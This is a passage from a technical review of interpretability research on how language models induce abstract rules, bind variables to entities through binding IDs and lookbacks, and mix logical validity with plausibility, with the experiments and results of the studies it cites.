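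The evidence comes from probes and from plots in which the residual stream traces an arc from layer to layer. Li and Webb trained each probe on one rule to detect whether the first word of the unfinished group was the right answer, then tested it on the other rule. In the first five layers, the probe always tracked the word's role, so its answer was always wrong under the new rule. This reversed over the next two layers, and after that the probe always tracked the right answer. This shows that the residual stream switches from encoding the word's role to encoding whether it is the answer in the middle of the network. But Li and Webb didn't intervene on the rotation itself, and what looks like a role may again be only a position.

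The missing stages may reflect the training task. Symbolic induction heads combine roles from several examples, and the prompts in this task had only one. Li and Webb suggest that models may need to train on more varied rules, with more uncertainty about which rule applies. Wessel found that pretrained models use all three types of head after a single example, but their training text contains patterns of every length.

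### New tokens or new combinations

The plain MLP's success is consistent with the theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues about unseen symbols, which covers only MLPs with a separate input for each symbol in each position. Li and Webb's MLP uses the same vector for a token in every position. Their test prompts also use the same vocabulary as the training prompts, so except in the runs with very few prompts, the test tokens had appeared in training and only their combinations were new.

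Diverse data can also help an MLP with symbols it has not seen in training, at least when it only has to judge whether two of them are the same. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, varied the number of symbols in this task. On unseen symbols, their MLP did clearly better than chance when the task had more than about 500 symbols, half of them used for training, and was almost perfect with more than about 4,000.

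Producing a new symbol is harder, even for transformers. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, trained transformers on logic problems, such as deriving B from "if A then B" and A, and kept 100 tokens out of training. The standard transformer failed when even one unseen token appeared. One reason is that it learns never to output tokens that are never correct. Another is that the output vectors of these tokens become nearly identical. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the vectors of two such tokens, a step of ordinary gradient descent gives

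$$\lVert w_i' - w_j' \rVert \le \left(1 - \eta\lambda + \eta r^2 p\right)\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, $r$ the maximum length of the model's final vector, and $p$ the highest probability that the model still gives either token. Once $p$ falls below $\lambda / r^2$, the two vectors move closer together with every step. Many models use the same vectors for input and output, so they also lose the ability to distinguish such tokens in their input.

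A head that copies tokens directly and 9,600 training symbols were enough to solve the problem when one token was unseen. When all the symbols were unseen, Lazić and colleagues also had to keep the token vectors fixed or periodically reset them. Data diversity therefore can't be the whole explanation if "symbolic" means working with any symbol at all.

Models can also lose the ability to infer an unfamiliar word's role from context during training. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, studied BERT models, which fill in missing words, at many points in training. They used probes to test whether a model represented a word as a noun or an adjective in sentences like "The dog is happy". When they replaced both words with random vectors, only the sentence structure indicated which was the noun and which was the adjective. The probes' accuracy on these sentences rose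 early in training, then fell to chance. In a small artificial version of the task, models could lose this ability and still use context to some extent when familiar nouns and adjectives traded places. Passing a test that reverses the roles of familiar tokens therefore doesn't show that a model can handle new ones.

### Inferring a hidden rule

In the ABA task, a single example reveals the rule. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) instead uses a task in which the rule changes without warning. On each trial, the model sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and must answer "left" or "right". The text then shows the correct response and a reward. After 15 to 32 trials, the correct response to every word reverses. A model that has inferred a common rule should change its answers for the other three words after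 seeing only one reversed answer.

Eleven Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters did this in 16.2% of the sessions in which they had learned the original answers. To see what distinguished these sessions, Zeng and Wang measured whether a change of rule shifts the model's state in the same direction for every word. If $d_i$ is the difference between the average states for word $i$ under the two rules, the parallelism score is

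$$\mathrm{PS} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \ne j}\ \cos(d_i, d_j)$$

A score of 1 means that the rule has the same direction for all words. The score was 0.50 in sessions with inference and 0.41 in those without, while word identity was almost perfectly decodable in both. This modest difference suggests that the rule signal depends less on the words when the model generalises.

Zeng and Wang then trained the models on other sequences of the same task, with varied words and trial orders. The share of sessions with inference rose to 76.1%, and a related parallelism score rose from 0.48 to 0.64. This fits the idea that varied data produces a token-independent code, but they did not compare varied with uniform training data.

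In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the models only to make such directions parallel, not to predict the next word. The share of sessions showing inference rose to 43.2%. The change helped much more in the middle and upper layers than in the lower ones. This is evidence that the geometry contributes to inference rather than merely accompanying it. But to compute the directions, they had to supply the rule for each trial during training. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information, and training with shuffled rule labels would show how much.

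### Tokens without fixed meaning

Another way to prevent memorisation is to change what every token means from one prompt to the next. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, did this with finite groups. A simple group is a clock with three hours, 0, 1 and 2, where adding 1 to 2 gives 0. Each training sequence assigns tokens to the elements of one or more groups at random, then lists up to 200 facts. With $k$, $m$ and $t$ for 0, 1 and 2, a short sequence might be:

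> mm = t, mk = m, mt =

The answer is $k$, but in another sequence $k$ could stand for 2 or belong to a different group.

A transformer with four layers learned to answer almost perfectly, even when neither the queried fact nor its reversed form ("tm = k") had appeared. It also generalised to groups with eight elements that were absent from training. The researchers identified three mechanisms beyond copying a repeated fact:

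- **Copying a reversed fact.** If "tm = k" has appeared, a head in the last layer attends to its answer and promotes $k$. The same head copies exact repetitions.
- **Recognising the identity element.** The fact "mk = m" shows that $k$ changes nothing. For the query "kt =", one head promotes both $k$ and $t$, and another suppresses $k$, which leaves $t$.
- **Cancellation.** For "mt =", the model promotes the tokens that belong to the same group, here $k$, $m$ and $t$. It then rules out $t$ and $m$, because $m$ combined with other elements has already given those answers. Only $k$ is left.

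In one causal test of these mechanisms, Todd and colleagues trained a 16-dimensional projection of the last attention layer's output to isolate the set of tokens in the group. When they replaced the projected part with its counterpart from another sequence, the model gave the predicted answer 99.8% of the time. Because they trained the projection to produce such answers, the result shows that the information can be separated and used, but not that the model itself treats it as one unit.

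These mechanisms work with whatever tokens fill the roles, but the model doesn't follow the laws of algebra in general. The copying head nearly always promotes the token it attends to, even when that token is the wrong answer, which can happen in groups where the order of the elements matters. Accuracy was only about 60% on problems designed to require chaining facts through associativity, the law that $(xy)z = x(yz)$. The model began to solve these problems last, after it had learned to copy and then to recognise identities and cancel. Because the tokens' meanings were random, the model couldn't store answers in them, but it still learned separate strategies, some more reliable than others.

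## Variable binding: how values are tied to roles and entities

A model that solves problems with arbitrary symbols has to keep track of what each symbol stands for in the current prompt. Ordinary text makes the same demand:

> The key is in the red box, and the coin is in the blue box.

Suppose a text says that a key is in a red box and a coin is in a blue box. To answer a question about where the coin is, a model must represent which object is in which box, which researchers call the binding problem. Representing only the objects and boxes mentioned isn't enough, because they would be the same if the key and the coin were swapped. The model can't get the answer from training, since coins aren't generally found in blue boxes, so it has to store the pairing in its activations as it reads.

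### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model marks both members of a pair with the same identifier, called a binding ID. In the example, "key" and "red" would get ID 0, and "coin" and "blue" would get ID 1. To find the coin, the model would look for the box with the same ID as "coin".

They also proposed that the model attaches an ID by adding a vector. For an entity $e$ (such as the coin) and an attribute $a$ (such as blue) in pair $k$, the states at the two words would be

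$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

where the $f$ terms depend only on the word and the $b$ terms only on the ID. The two vectors for an ID can differ, as long as the model can recognise that they belong together.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. Their prompts stated, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. When they replaced the state at "France" with the state at the first country in another prompt, such as Italy, the model answered as if Alice lived in Italy's capital, but its answer about Bob stayed the same. The state at a country therefore seems to contain the country and its ID, but not the name of the person who lives there.

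A more precise experiment exchanged only the IDs. Averaged over many prompts, the difference between the states at the second and first countries should be $b_A(1) - b_A(0)$, because the parts that depend on particular countries cancel out. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should make the model swap the two people's cities. The table shows how often the model still preferred the original answer:

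| IDs exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and people | 97% | 99% |

The measure compares only the two cities, so a model that had lost track of the pairs would score about 50%. Scores near zero mean the model consistently chose the other person's city. The last row is also hard to explain as damage, because two exchanges restore the original pairing. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

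The IDs also transferred between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the differences between IDs with those from another task. Accuracy was 80% with IDs from sentences about people's favourite foods and 71% with IDs from coloured shapes. It was 88% with IDs from the same task and 31% with random vectors. At least for these simple tasks, the model seems to reuse largely the same set of IDs.

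It is less clear what an ID encodes. Feng and Steinhardt changed the word positions that attention uses, and the model's answers hardly changed. They concluded that the model looks up the ID rather than the position. But the model had computed the words' states in the original order, so those states could still record which pair came first. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found such a record in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* and called it an ordering ID. It occupies a small part of the activation, and editing it changes which attribute the model ties to which entity. The ID therefore seems to encode a pair's place in the order, such as "first" or "second".

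Multiple-choice questions are an exception. Feng and Steinhardt tested Tulu-13B, a model trained to follow instructions, on prompts that listed "Positive" and "Negative" with letter labels, followed by a film review. The state at the end of an option already contained its letter, so copying that state into a prompt with the labels swapped was nearly enough to change the answer. The model bound the label directly to the option, without a shared ID.

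### Lookbacks

The binding-ID account doesn't explain how a model uses an ID to fetch an answer. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, using short stories about what people believe. In one story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other has done. The model must say what Carla believes is in the cup.

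They propose that the model uses a mechanism they call a lookback:

1. **Reference.** The model gives "Carla" an ordering ID meaning "second character" and "cup" one meaning "second object".
2. **Address.** It copies both IDs to the position of "coffee", which also has its own ordering ID, "second drink".
3. **Pointer.** When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their IDs to the final position as well.
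4. **Match.** An attention head at the final position turns the pointer into a query. The query matches the key that the head computes from the address, so the head attends to "coffee".
5. **Payload.** The head brings back the ID "second drink", but not yet the word "coffee".

A second lookback then uses "second drink" as its pointer. The pointer matches the same ID at "coffee", and this time the payload is the word itself, much as retrieval heads turn a role into a word in the ABA circuit. An induction head needs only one copy, because the current token serves as its own pointer.

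Storing addresses this way makes sense when a model processes the story before the question. The story doesn't indicate which fact will be needed, so the model stores each one where it can retrieve it later.

The best evidence comes from patching the final position. Prakash and colleagues ran the model on another story, in which Carla came first and filled the cup with tea, and inserted the final position's state into the original run. From layer 56 of 80, this changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea", as it would if the state already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52, it changed the answer to "beer". Beer is the first drink in the original story but the right answer to neither story, so the patched state must have carried something like "first drink".

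Another experiment tested the two copies of the ordering IDs, the pointer and the address, by swapping the IDs at the characters and objects. When the researchers held the hidden states at the drinks fixed, swapping the IDs between layers 20 and 34 made the model choose the other drink, because only the pointer had changed. When they let the states at the drinks change too, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the new pointer matched the new address. Simply damaging the model wouldn't produce this pattern.

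If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model should also be able to answer what Bob believes is in the cup. Patching activations at the sentence about what Bob can see changed the answer between layers 10 and 23, and patching them at the question changed it after layer 31. Between those ranges, only patching both worked. We would expect this if the sentence held an address and the question held a pointer. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the payload is Carla's ordering ID, but they say that stories with two characters can't establish this.

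They found the same mechanism in Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion. On separate, more varied belief questions, Llama 3 again seemed to use lookbacks, but different parts of the activation held the information. A model may therefore repeat the same procedure in different settings without using the same vectors, which limits how far one can generalise from the transfer that Feng and Steinhardt found. The stories were also very simple. With three characters, none of the three models consistently solved the questions that depended on who could see whom.

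### Three ways to find an item in a list

An ordering ID works well when it only has to distinguish two or three items. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied lists of 3 to 20 facts in nine Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks included remembering which object is in which box and who played which instrument. All nine models were tested on two of the tasks, and two models were tested on all ten.

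They designed pairs of prompts to distinguish three possible mechanisms:

| Prompt | First fact | Second fact | Third fact | Fourth fact | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Other | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

The researchers copied the state at the final position from the other prompt into the original one, just before the layer at which the model fetches the answer. Without patching, the answer is "tea". With it, each mechanism predicts a different answer:

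- The positional mechanism looks up a fact by its place in the list. Ann's fact is second in the other prompt, so the model should give the second item in the original, "jam".
- The lexical mechanism looks up the word in the question. The pointer is "Ann", and Ann loves ale in the original, so the model should say "ale".
- The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. The answer in the other prompt is "pie", so the model should find "pie" in the original and say that.

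The reflexive mechanism helps the model answer questions such as "Who loves tea?" Attention only reaches backwards, so the position of "Tim" can't collect the later word "tea", and the model can't find "Tim" by looking for a position marked "tea". Instead, the position of "tea" can collect a pointer to "Tim", which the model then uses to find the name when it processes the question.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether this pointer differs from the answer by changing the answer in the other prompt to "cod", a word absent from the original prompt. The model didn't output "cod" after patching, presumably because the pointer had nothing to refer to there. It output "cod" when they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer.

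All three mechanisms mattered. In lists of 20 facts, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer when it pointed to the beginning or end of the list. When it pointed to the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby facts, so the model might use the eighth or tenth fact when the mechanism pointed to the ninth.

This is probably because the model represents neighbouring middle positions too similarly. Probes easily identified the first and last facts from the model's activations but often confused those in between, especially in longer lists. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms are more precise, since a word in the list either matches or doesn't. The model relies more on the lexical mechanism when the answer comes last in its fact, and more on the reflexive one when the answer comes first.

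Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in a formula for the score of the answer in fact $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P,\ \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the facts that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, while the other two terms each add weight to a single fact. The researchers fitted the weights to results from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 on new combinations of the three indices. A version that used only an exact position scored 0.44, worse than assigning equal probability to every fact (0.50).

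The formula predicts averages over many patched prompts, so it is less informative about any single answer. Patching also makes the mechanisms indicate different answers, whereas in ordinary prompts they all indicate the same one. When the researchers made two of the mechanisms indicate the same answer, the model nearly always gave that answer.

Only the positional mechanism uses a pointer that is independent of content. The lexical pointer contains the word in the question, and the reflexive pointer identifies the answer. But neither has to rely on associations from training, because the model can look up "Ann" without a learned link between Ann and ale. The same procedure can therefore work for any pairing of words, even if the pointer specifies a particular word.

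### Learning to follow a chain of variables

In a computer program, a variable's value may be another variable, so a single lookup isn't always enough:

```
k=2
b=7
j=k
w=j
#w:
```

If a program sets k = 2, j = k and w = j, and its last line asks for the value of w, the answer is 2 because w refers to j and j refers to k. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 450,000 programs of this kind. Each program had 16 assignments, many of them irrelevant to the answer, which was one to four steps away.

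The model learned in three phases. By step 800, it had learned only that the answer is a digit, and its accuracy was about 12%. Accuracy then rose abruptly to 56% as the model learned two shortcuts: answering with the number on the first line or the number on the second. These often worked because long chains tended to start early in the program. Much later in training, accuracy rose abruptly again and eventually exceeded 99.9%.

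To find the final mechanism, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and patched the resulting activations into the original run, one position and layer at a time. In the example, they might change 2 to 5 and see where patching makes the model answer 5. The value moves along the right-hand sides of the assignments, from "2" to the "k" in "j=k" and then to the "j" in "w=j", mainly in layers 6 to 9. It then reaches the "w" in the question, and heads in layer 11 carry it to the final position. One head in layer 8 handles both the second and third steps, which suggests the model reuses part of the procedure.

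The model also stores numbers and variable names in different parts of the residual stream. Swapping only the part for numbers had the predicted effect 92% of the time, compared with 87% for names.

The second-line shortcut faded, but the first-line one survived. Even at the end of training, when the answer was on the first line, the model usually sent it straight to the final position in the early layers. The general mechanism overrode this shortcut when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. When Wu and colleagues tested programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines, accuracy fell sharply for answers on the first line but stayed high for answers further down. A model can therefore learn a general procedure and still use a fragile shortcut wherever the shortcut worked in training.

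The general mechanism also seemed to handle chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not on the first two lines. This is hard to explain, because moving a value one step per layer would take more than 12 layers. Guessing may be easier on very long chains, because they leave few irrelevant assignments and so few other numbers to choose from.

Wu and colleagues also tried to read every variable's current value from the model's state at the end of each line. Their best probe was right for only 31% of the assigned variables. They suggest that the model tracks only the relevant variables, but nothing before the question on the last line shows which ones are relevant. It seems more likely that the model stores each value at the point in the program where it is assigned.

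### Binding objects in images

Vision-language models face the same problem when they have to say which object is to the left of another. Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, studied five such models using images of three objects in a row or column. As in the stories about Bob and Carla, patching the final token position transferred the correct object's place in earlier layers and its colour only in later layers.

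Most of the information about where objects were came from the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into vectors for the language model. This information was spread over strips of background as well as the objects. Swapping the vectors for two objects reliably changed the answer only when the surrounding strips were swapped too. Removing this information lowered accuracy, though it stayed above chance, and the language model formed its own ordering information in the middle layers.

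Strengthening the encoder's signal also helped with photographs. It corrected 40% of the errors made by a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 54% of those made by a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL model, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the strength separately for each image, but the improvement persisted when they chose it on one set of images and tested it on another. The signal seems fairly abstract, since a direction learned from side-by-side objects corrected 33% of errors about vertically arranged objects, while a direction learned for vertical arrangements corrected 35%.

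### Comparison with variables and pointers in a program

A program stores a value at a numbered address, and a pointer is a copy of that number. The address doesn't depend on the value, so the same instruction can fetch a name or a price. Ordering IDs don't depend on the value either. The lexical mechanism is more like a programming language's dictionary, which finds an entry by its key. The reflexive mechanism has no close equivalent, because its pointer already identifies the answer.

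A language model's addresses are vectors, which match by degree, whereas computer memory addresses match exactly. Feng and Steinhardt found that LLaMA could no longer distinguish two entities when their binding IDs were too similar, and the confusion between items in the middle of long lists looks like the same problem. Attention also blends the values at matching positions unless one match is much stronger than the others.

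A program can follow a chain of pointers for as long as necessary, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers to do so before it produces the next token. It can continue if it writes down intermediate results.

A program changes a variable by overwriting its old value, but a transformer can't revise what it computed at earlier positions. If the coin later moves to the red box, the record that it was in the blue one remains, and the model has to prioritize the newer record. The stories and lists described here give each entity only one value, so they don't test how a model handles such changes. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) addresses them.

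Unlike a program, which uses one system of addresses for all its data, language models seem to have several ways of binding, and which one they use depends partly on the format of the prompt. Some binding IDs work across tasks, but Llama 3 stores the information for its lookbacks differently in different sets of stories, and Tulu binds multiple-choice labels without binding IDs.

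## How familiar content affects the circuits

When a text ties a coin to a blue box, nothing the model learned in training favours another box. In a logical argument, what the model has learned may favour the wrong answer:

> Everything with fins lives in the desert. Dolphins have fins. So dolphins live in the desert.

This argument is valid, because its conclusion must be true if its premises are, but the conclusion is unbelievable. A reasoner shows a content effect when its judgments of validity depend on how believable the subject matter is. Psychologists have long known that people sometimes reject valid arguments like this one and very often accept invalid arguments whose conclusions they believe. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found the same tendency in language models of that time.

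It persists in more recent ones. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 judged validity correctly when it had to answer immediately:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
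| Valid argument | 100% | 60.9% |
| Invalid argument | 67.5% | 98.0% |

The size of the content effect is the average advantage the model gets when belief and logic agree:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(100 - 60.9) + (98.0 - 67.5)\big] \approx 34.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

Across the ten models it ranged from 6 to 42 points. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, it ranged from −1 to 15.

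An error on the dolphin argument could have three explanations. The model may never have represented the logical relation between premises and conclusion. It may have represented the relation, but its knowledge of dolphins overrode it. Or it may represent the relation and the content together, with no signal for validity that is the same for dolphins and for arbitrary letters. Researchers still dispute whether models learn content-independent reasoning, as the organisers of a 2026 SemEval competition on the problem note.

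### A circuit that rules out the repeated term

Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, traced how GPT-2 Medium completes a syllogism made of letters:

> All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are

The right continuation is C, but B is tempting because it followed "A are" the first time. Kim and colleagues patched activations between intact prompts and prompts in which a new letter replaced the second B, which breaks the link between the premises. In other prompts they replaced all the letters. They propose that the circuit works as follows:

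- Fairly early heads copy B to the final position, much as induction heads would.
- At the second B, induction heads register that B has occurred before.
- At C, a head in layer 11 attends to the second B and writes a signal that lowers B's logit.
- Later heads carry this signal and the identity of C to the final position, where C overtakes B.

The circuit works for any letters and for numbers. When the researchers ablated every head outside it, the model's preference for C returned in full. But the circuit is abstract only in a limited sense, because it rules out the repeated term and copies the remaining one, which is different from inferring that everything in A is also in C. All the syllogisms in the study were valid. "All A are B. Some B are C" repeats the same term, but it doesn't follow that all A are C, so it would be a good test of whether these heads depend on the logic or just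 the repetition.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the letters with words. Some arguments had true premises (men are humans, humans are mortal) and others had a false one (pilots are people, people are blond). Removing the circuit impaired the model on both, so the model doesn't use an entirely different process for familiar content. The circuit alone was enough for the arguments with true premises but not for those with a false one.

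They conclude that other heads, which carry world knowledge, contaminate the circuit. The best evidence comes from changing the argument's subject, such as "pilots". The subject should not affect the choice between "people" and "blond", because "blond" follows whatever the subject is. With letters, changing the subject had no average effect on the difference between the two logits. With words, it reduced the difference by 0.66, though the effect varied widely between arguments.

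The circuit's failure on false premises is harder to explain as contamination. If the heads outside the circuit only pushed the model towards familiar answers, removing them should have helped. The circuit failed without them, so the model evidently needed some of them to get the right answer. Words can also lower accuracy when they agree with familiar facts. Pythia-410M was right 99% of the time with letters, 51% with words in false premises and only 40% with words in true ones.

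Competition between the circuit and other heads best fits the GPT-2 results. The same circuit contributes to all three types of argument, while other heads add influences that depend on the words. The circuit's own heads may also respond to the words, just as symbol abstraction heads keep some information about which tokens they compare.

### Overlapping directions for "valid" and "true"

Bertolazzi and colleagues found evidence that larger models mix validity with content more directly. They averaged the residual stream just before the answer over arguments the model called valid, and subtracted the average over those it called invalid:

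$$v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{valid}} - \mu_{\text{invalid}}, \qquad v_{\text{plausibility}} = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

The plausibility vector came from a separate task, in which the model judged single statements true or false. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3, the plausibility and validity vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64 in the layers where they controlled the model's answers. Vectors for two unrelated judgments, such as whether a request is harmful, had cosine similarities of −0.17 to 0.13 with the validity vector.

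The overlap also affects behaviour. Nine of the ten models had at least one layer where a vector from one task reversed more than 75% of the judgments in the other. Models and prompts with more similar vectors also tended to show larger content effects.

Part of this overlap could come from the method, because the researchers sorted the arguments by the model's answers rather than their actual validity. The accuracies in the table above imply that roughly two thirds of the arguments Qwen 2.5 called valid had believable conclusions, compared with roughly a third of those it called invalid. The validity vector would therefore partly reflect plausibility even if the model represented the two separately. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the two vectors stayed about as similar when step-by-step reasoning nearly removed the bias from the answers.

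The vectors might also overlap because the answer words "valid" and "true" are close in meaning. This would fit with the vectors working best in late layers, where a model is preparing its output. Asking the model to answer with arbitrary labels, such as "X" and "Y", would test this.

The step-by-step reasoning result also means that overlapping directions aren't enough to cause a content effect. The model's written steps may make the right conclusion clear enough to outweigh any influence plausibility has on its answer.

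Bertolazzi and colleagues also tried to separate the two concepts. They subtracted the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged arguments. In Qwen 2.5, the content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they were spread more evenly. If the bias had been masking an intact validity signal, accuracy should have risen more.

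### Steering models towards validity

Other interventions also raise accuracy, which might suggest that the models had represented validity but did not use it. In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) averaged a model's activations on arguments it had judged correctly, subtracted the average for arguments it had misjudged, and added a multiple of the difference to its activations on new arguments. They also tried an adaptive version that chooses the direction of the change separately for each argument.

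| Model | Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | Fixed | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | Fixed | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | Adaptive | 77.8% → 92.6% | 17.5 → 4.0 |

These content effects aren't comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues, because the measure also counts any difference in accuracy between valid and invalid arguments. A model that answers "valid" too often would score badly even if belief had no influence on it. The vector mostly pushed the model towards one answer, improving accuracy on valid arguments in one direction and on invalid arguments in the other, so some of the improvement in the smallest Llama may come from correcting a general preference for one answer.

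No fixed vector helped the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The adaptive method compares the model's activation on a new argument with stored activations from labelled arguments. If most of the closest matches are valid, it pushes the model towards "valid". Otherwise, it pushes the model towards "invalid". Its success means that, for many of these errors, the activations contained information about validity that was not reflected in the model's answers.

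The model may still have represented something less than validity. The new arguments followed the same logical forms as the stored ones, so the closest matches may have been arguments of the same form, such as those with two premises beginning with "all". In that case, the link from form to validity would come from the researchers' labels. Transfer to other tasks was mixed. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, the fixed vector raised the smallest Llama from 49.6% to 53.6% but lowered Gemma from 62.2% to 52.2%.

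In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to take a model's activation on an argument about flowers and water and predict its activation on the same kind of argument about X and Y. They then blended the prediction into the model's computation. Their score multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap between arguments where logic and belief agree and arguments where they conflict. The average score across six models rose from 58.1 to 97.0.

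The networks trained only on English, but they also raised the score from 47.8 to 85.6 in six other widely used languages, and from 52.0 to 68.4 in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. What they learned therefore does not depend on English words. However, their training used the correct answers to pull each argument towards letter versions with the same validity and away from those with the opposite validity. The networks may therefore have learned to classify arguments as valid or invalid themselves and pass the result to the model.

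### Content and relations in everyday reasoning

Content also matters outside formal logic. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) compared people and language models on everyday scenarios. In one, a drink or dish is on a table and someone turns on the stove. When the item was coffee, 79% of people correctly said that it gets colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew. Models showed similar patterns.

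To find the heads responsible, Studdiford and Lupyan patched each head's output between prompts that differed in one detail. For example, if a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north. Changing "north" to "south" changes the answer, but replacing the painting with a mountain should not. Some heads responded mainly to the relation and others mainly to the content, so the models did represent the relation to some extent.

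In Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, ablating the content-sensitive heads reduced the match with human answers much more than ablating the relation-sensitive heads, which had even less effect than ablating random heads. This suggests that the model represents the relation but makes little use of it, although the test favours content-sensitive heads because human answers also depend heavily on content. Content-sensitive heads also tend to lie in earlier layers, where removing a head can disrupt more of the later computation. Across 15 models, ablating them also reduced accuracy more than ablating relation-sensitive heads, though the statistical evidence for that difference was much weaker.

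### How often two words must occur together

Familiarity can also determine whether a model represents a relation in a simple form at all. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied linear maps such as the one that turns a representation of France into one of Paris. They used models with public training data, counted how often the two terms of each fact appeared together in that data, and measured how often using the map in reverse changed the model's answer.

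Maps exceeded 90% on this measure once the pairs in a relation had occurred together often enough on average:

| Model | Average co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo (7B) | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo (1B) | about 4,000 |

In the OLMo models, it made no difference whether a relation reached this level early or late in training. Map quality correlated at 0.82 with how often the pairs occurred together, and less strongly with how often each term occurred (0.66 and 0.59). Some rarer relations also had good maps, so the thresholds are not strict requirements. The evidence is correlational, because Merullo and colleagues didn't change the training data to see whether the maps changed.

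This supports a familiarity account of lexical relations, which link particular words. The simple map for "capital of" seems to depend on repeated exposure to particular country-capital pairs, whereas one might expect a general operation to work for any country whose capital the model knows. This dependence fits the earlier evidence that the map works largely because a country's representation already favours its capital.

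Even so, a model may have learned a relation that no linear map captures. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B named the constellation correctly 84% of the time after a few examples, although the linear map worked in only 44% of cases. The model may represent this relation in a nonlinear form, or store each star's constellation separately. Any system would also need to encounter these facts before it could recall them, since nobody can work out a star's constellation from its name.

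This evidence is of little use for understanding rules over arbitrary tokens, such as ABA, which don't depend on learned links between words. The pattern or the prompt format may be familiar in those cases, but counts of word pairs can't measure the familiarity of either. Explaining rule induction by familiarity would therefore require different evidence, such as the experiments that tied tokens to one role in training.

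### Negation in new sentences

A function vector can apply a task to new words, but a relation such as negation also has to work in sentences with different structures. Philosophers call this systematicity. For example, anyone who understands "The cat didn't chase the dog" can also understand "The dog didn't chase the cat". *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) tested GPT-J and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 for systematicity on sentences from online reviews.

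One task was to find the negating word ("not", "no" or "n't"), and another was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it negates. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope is "call customer service often". The researchers extracted vectors from prompts with ten examples and applied them to new sentences without examples. They counted only sentences that the model got right when given the examples.

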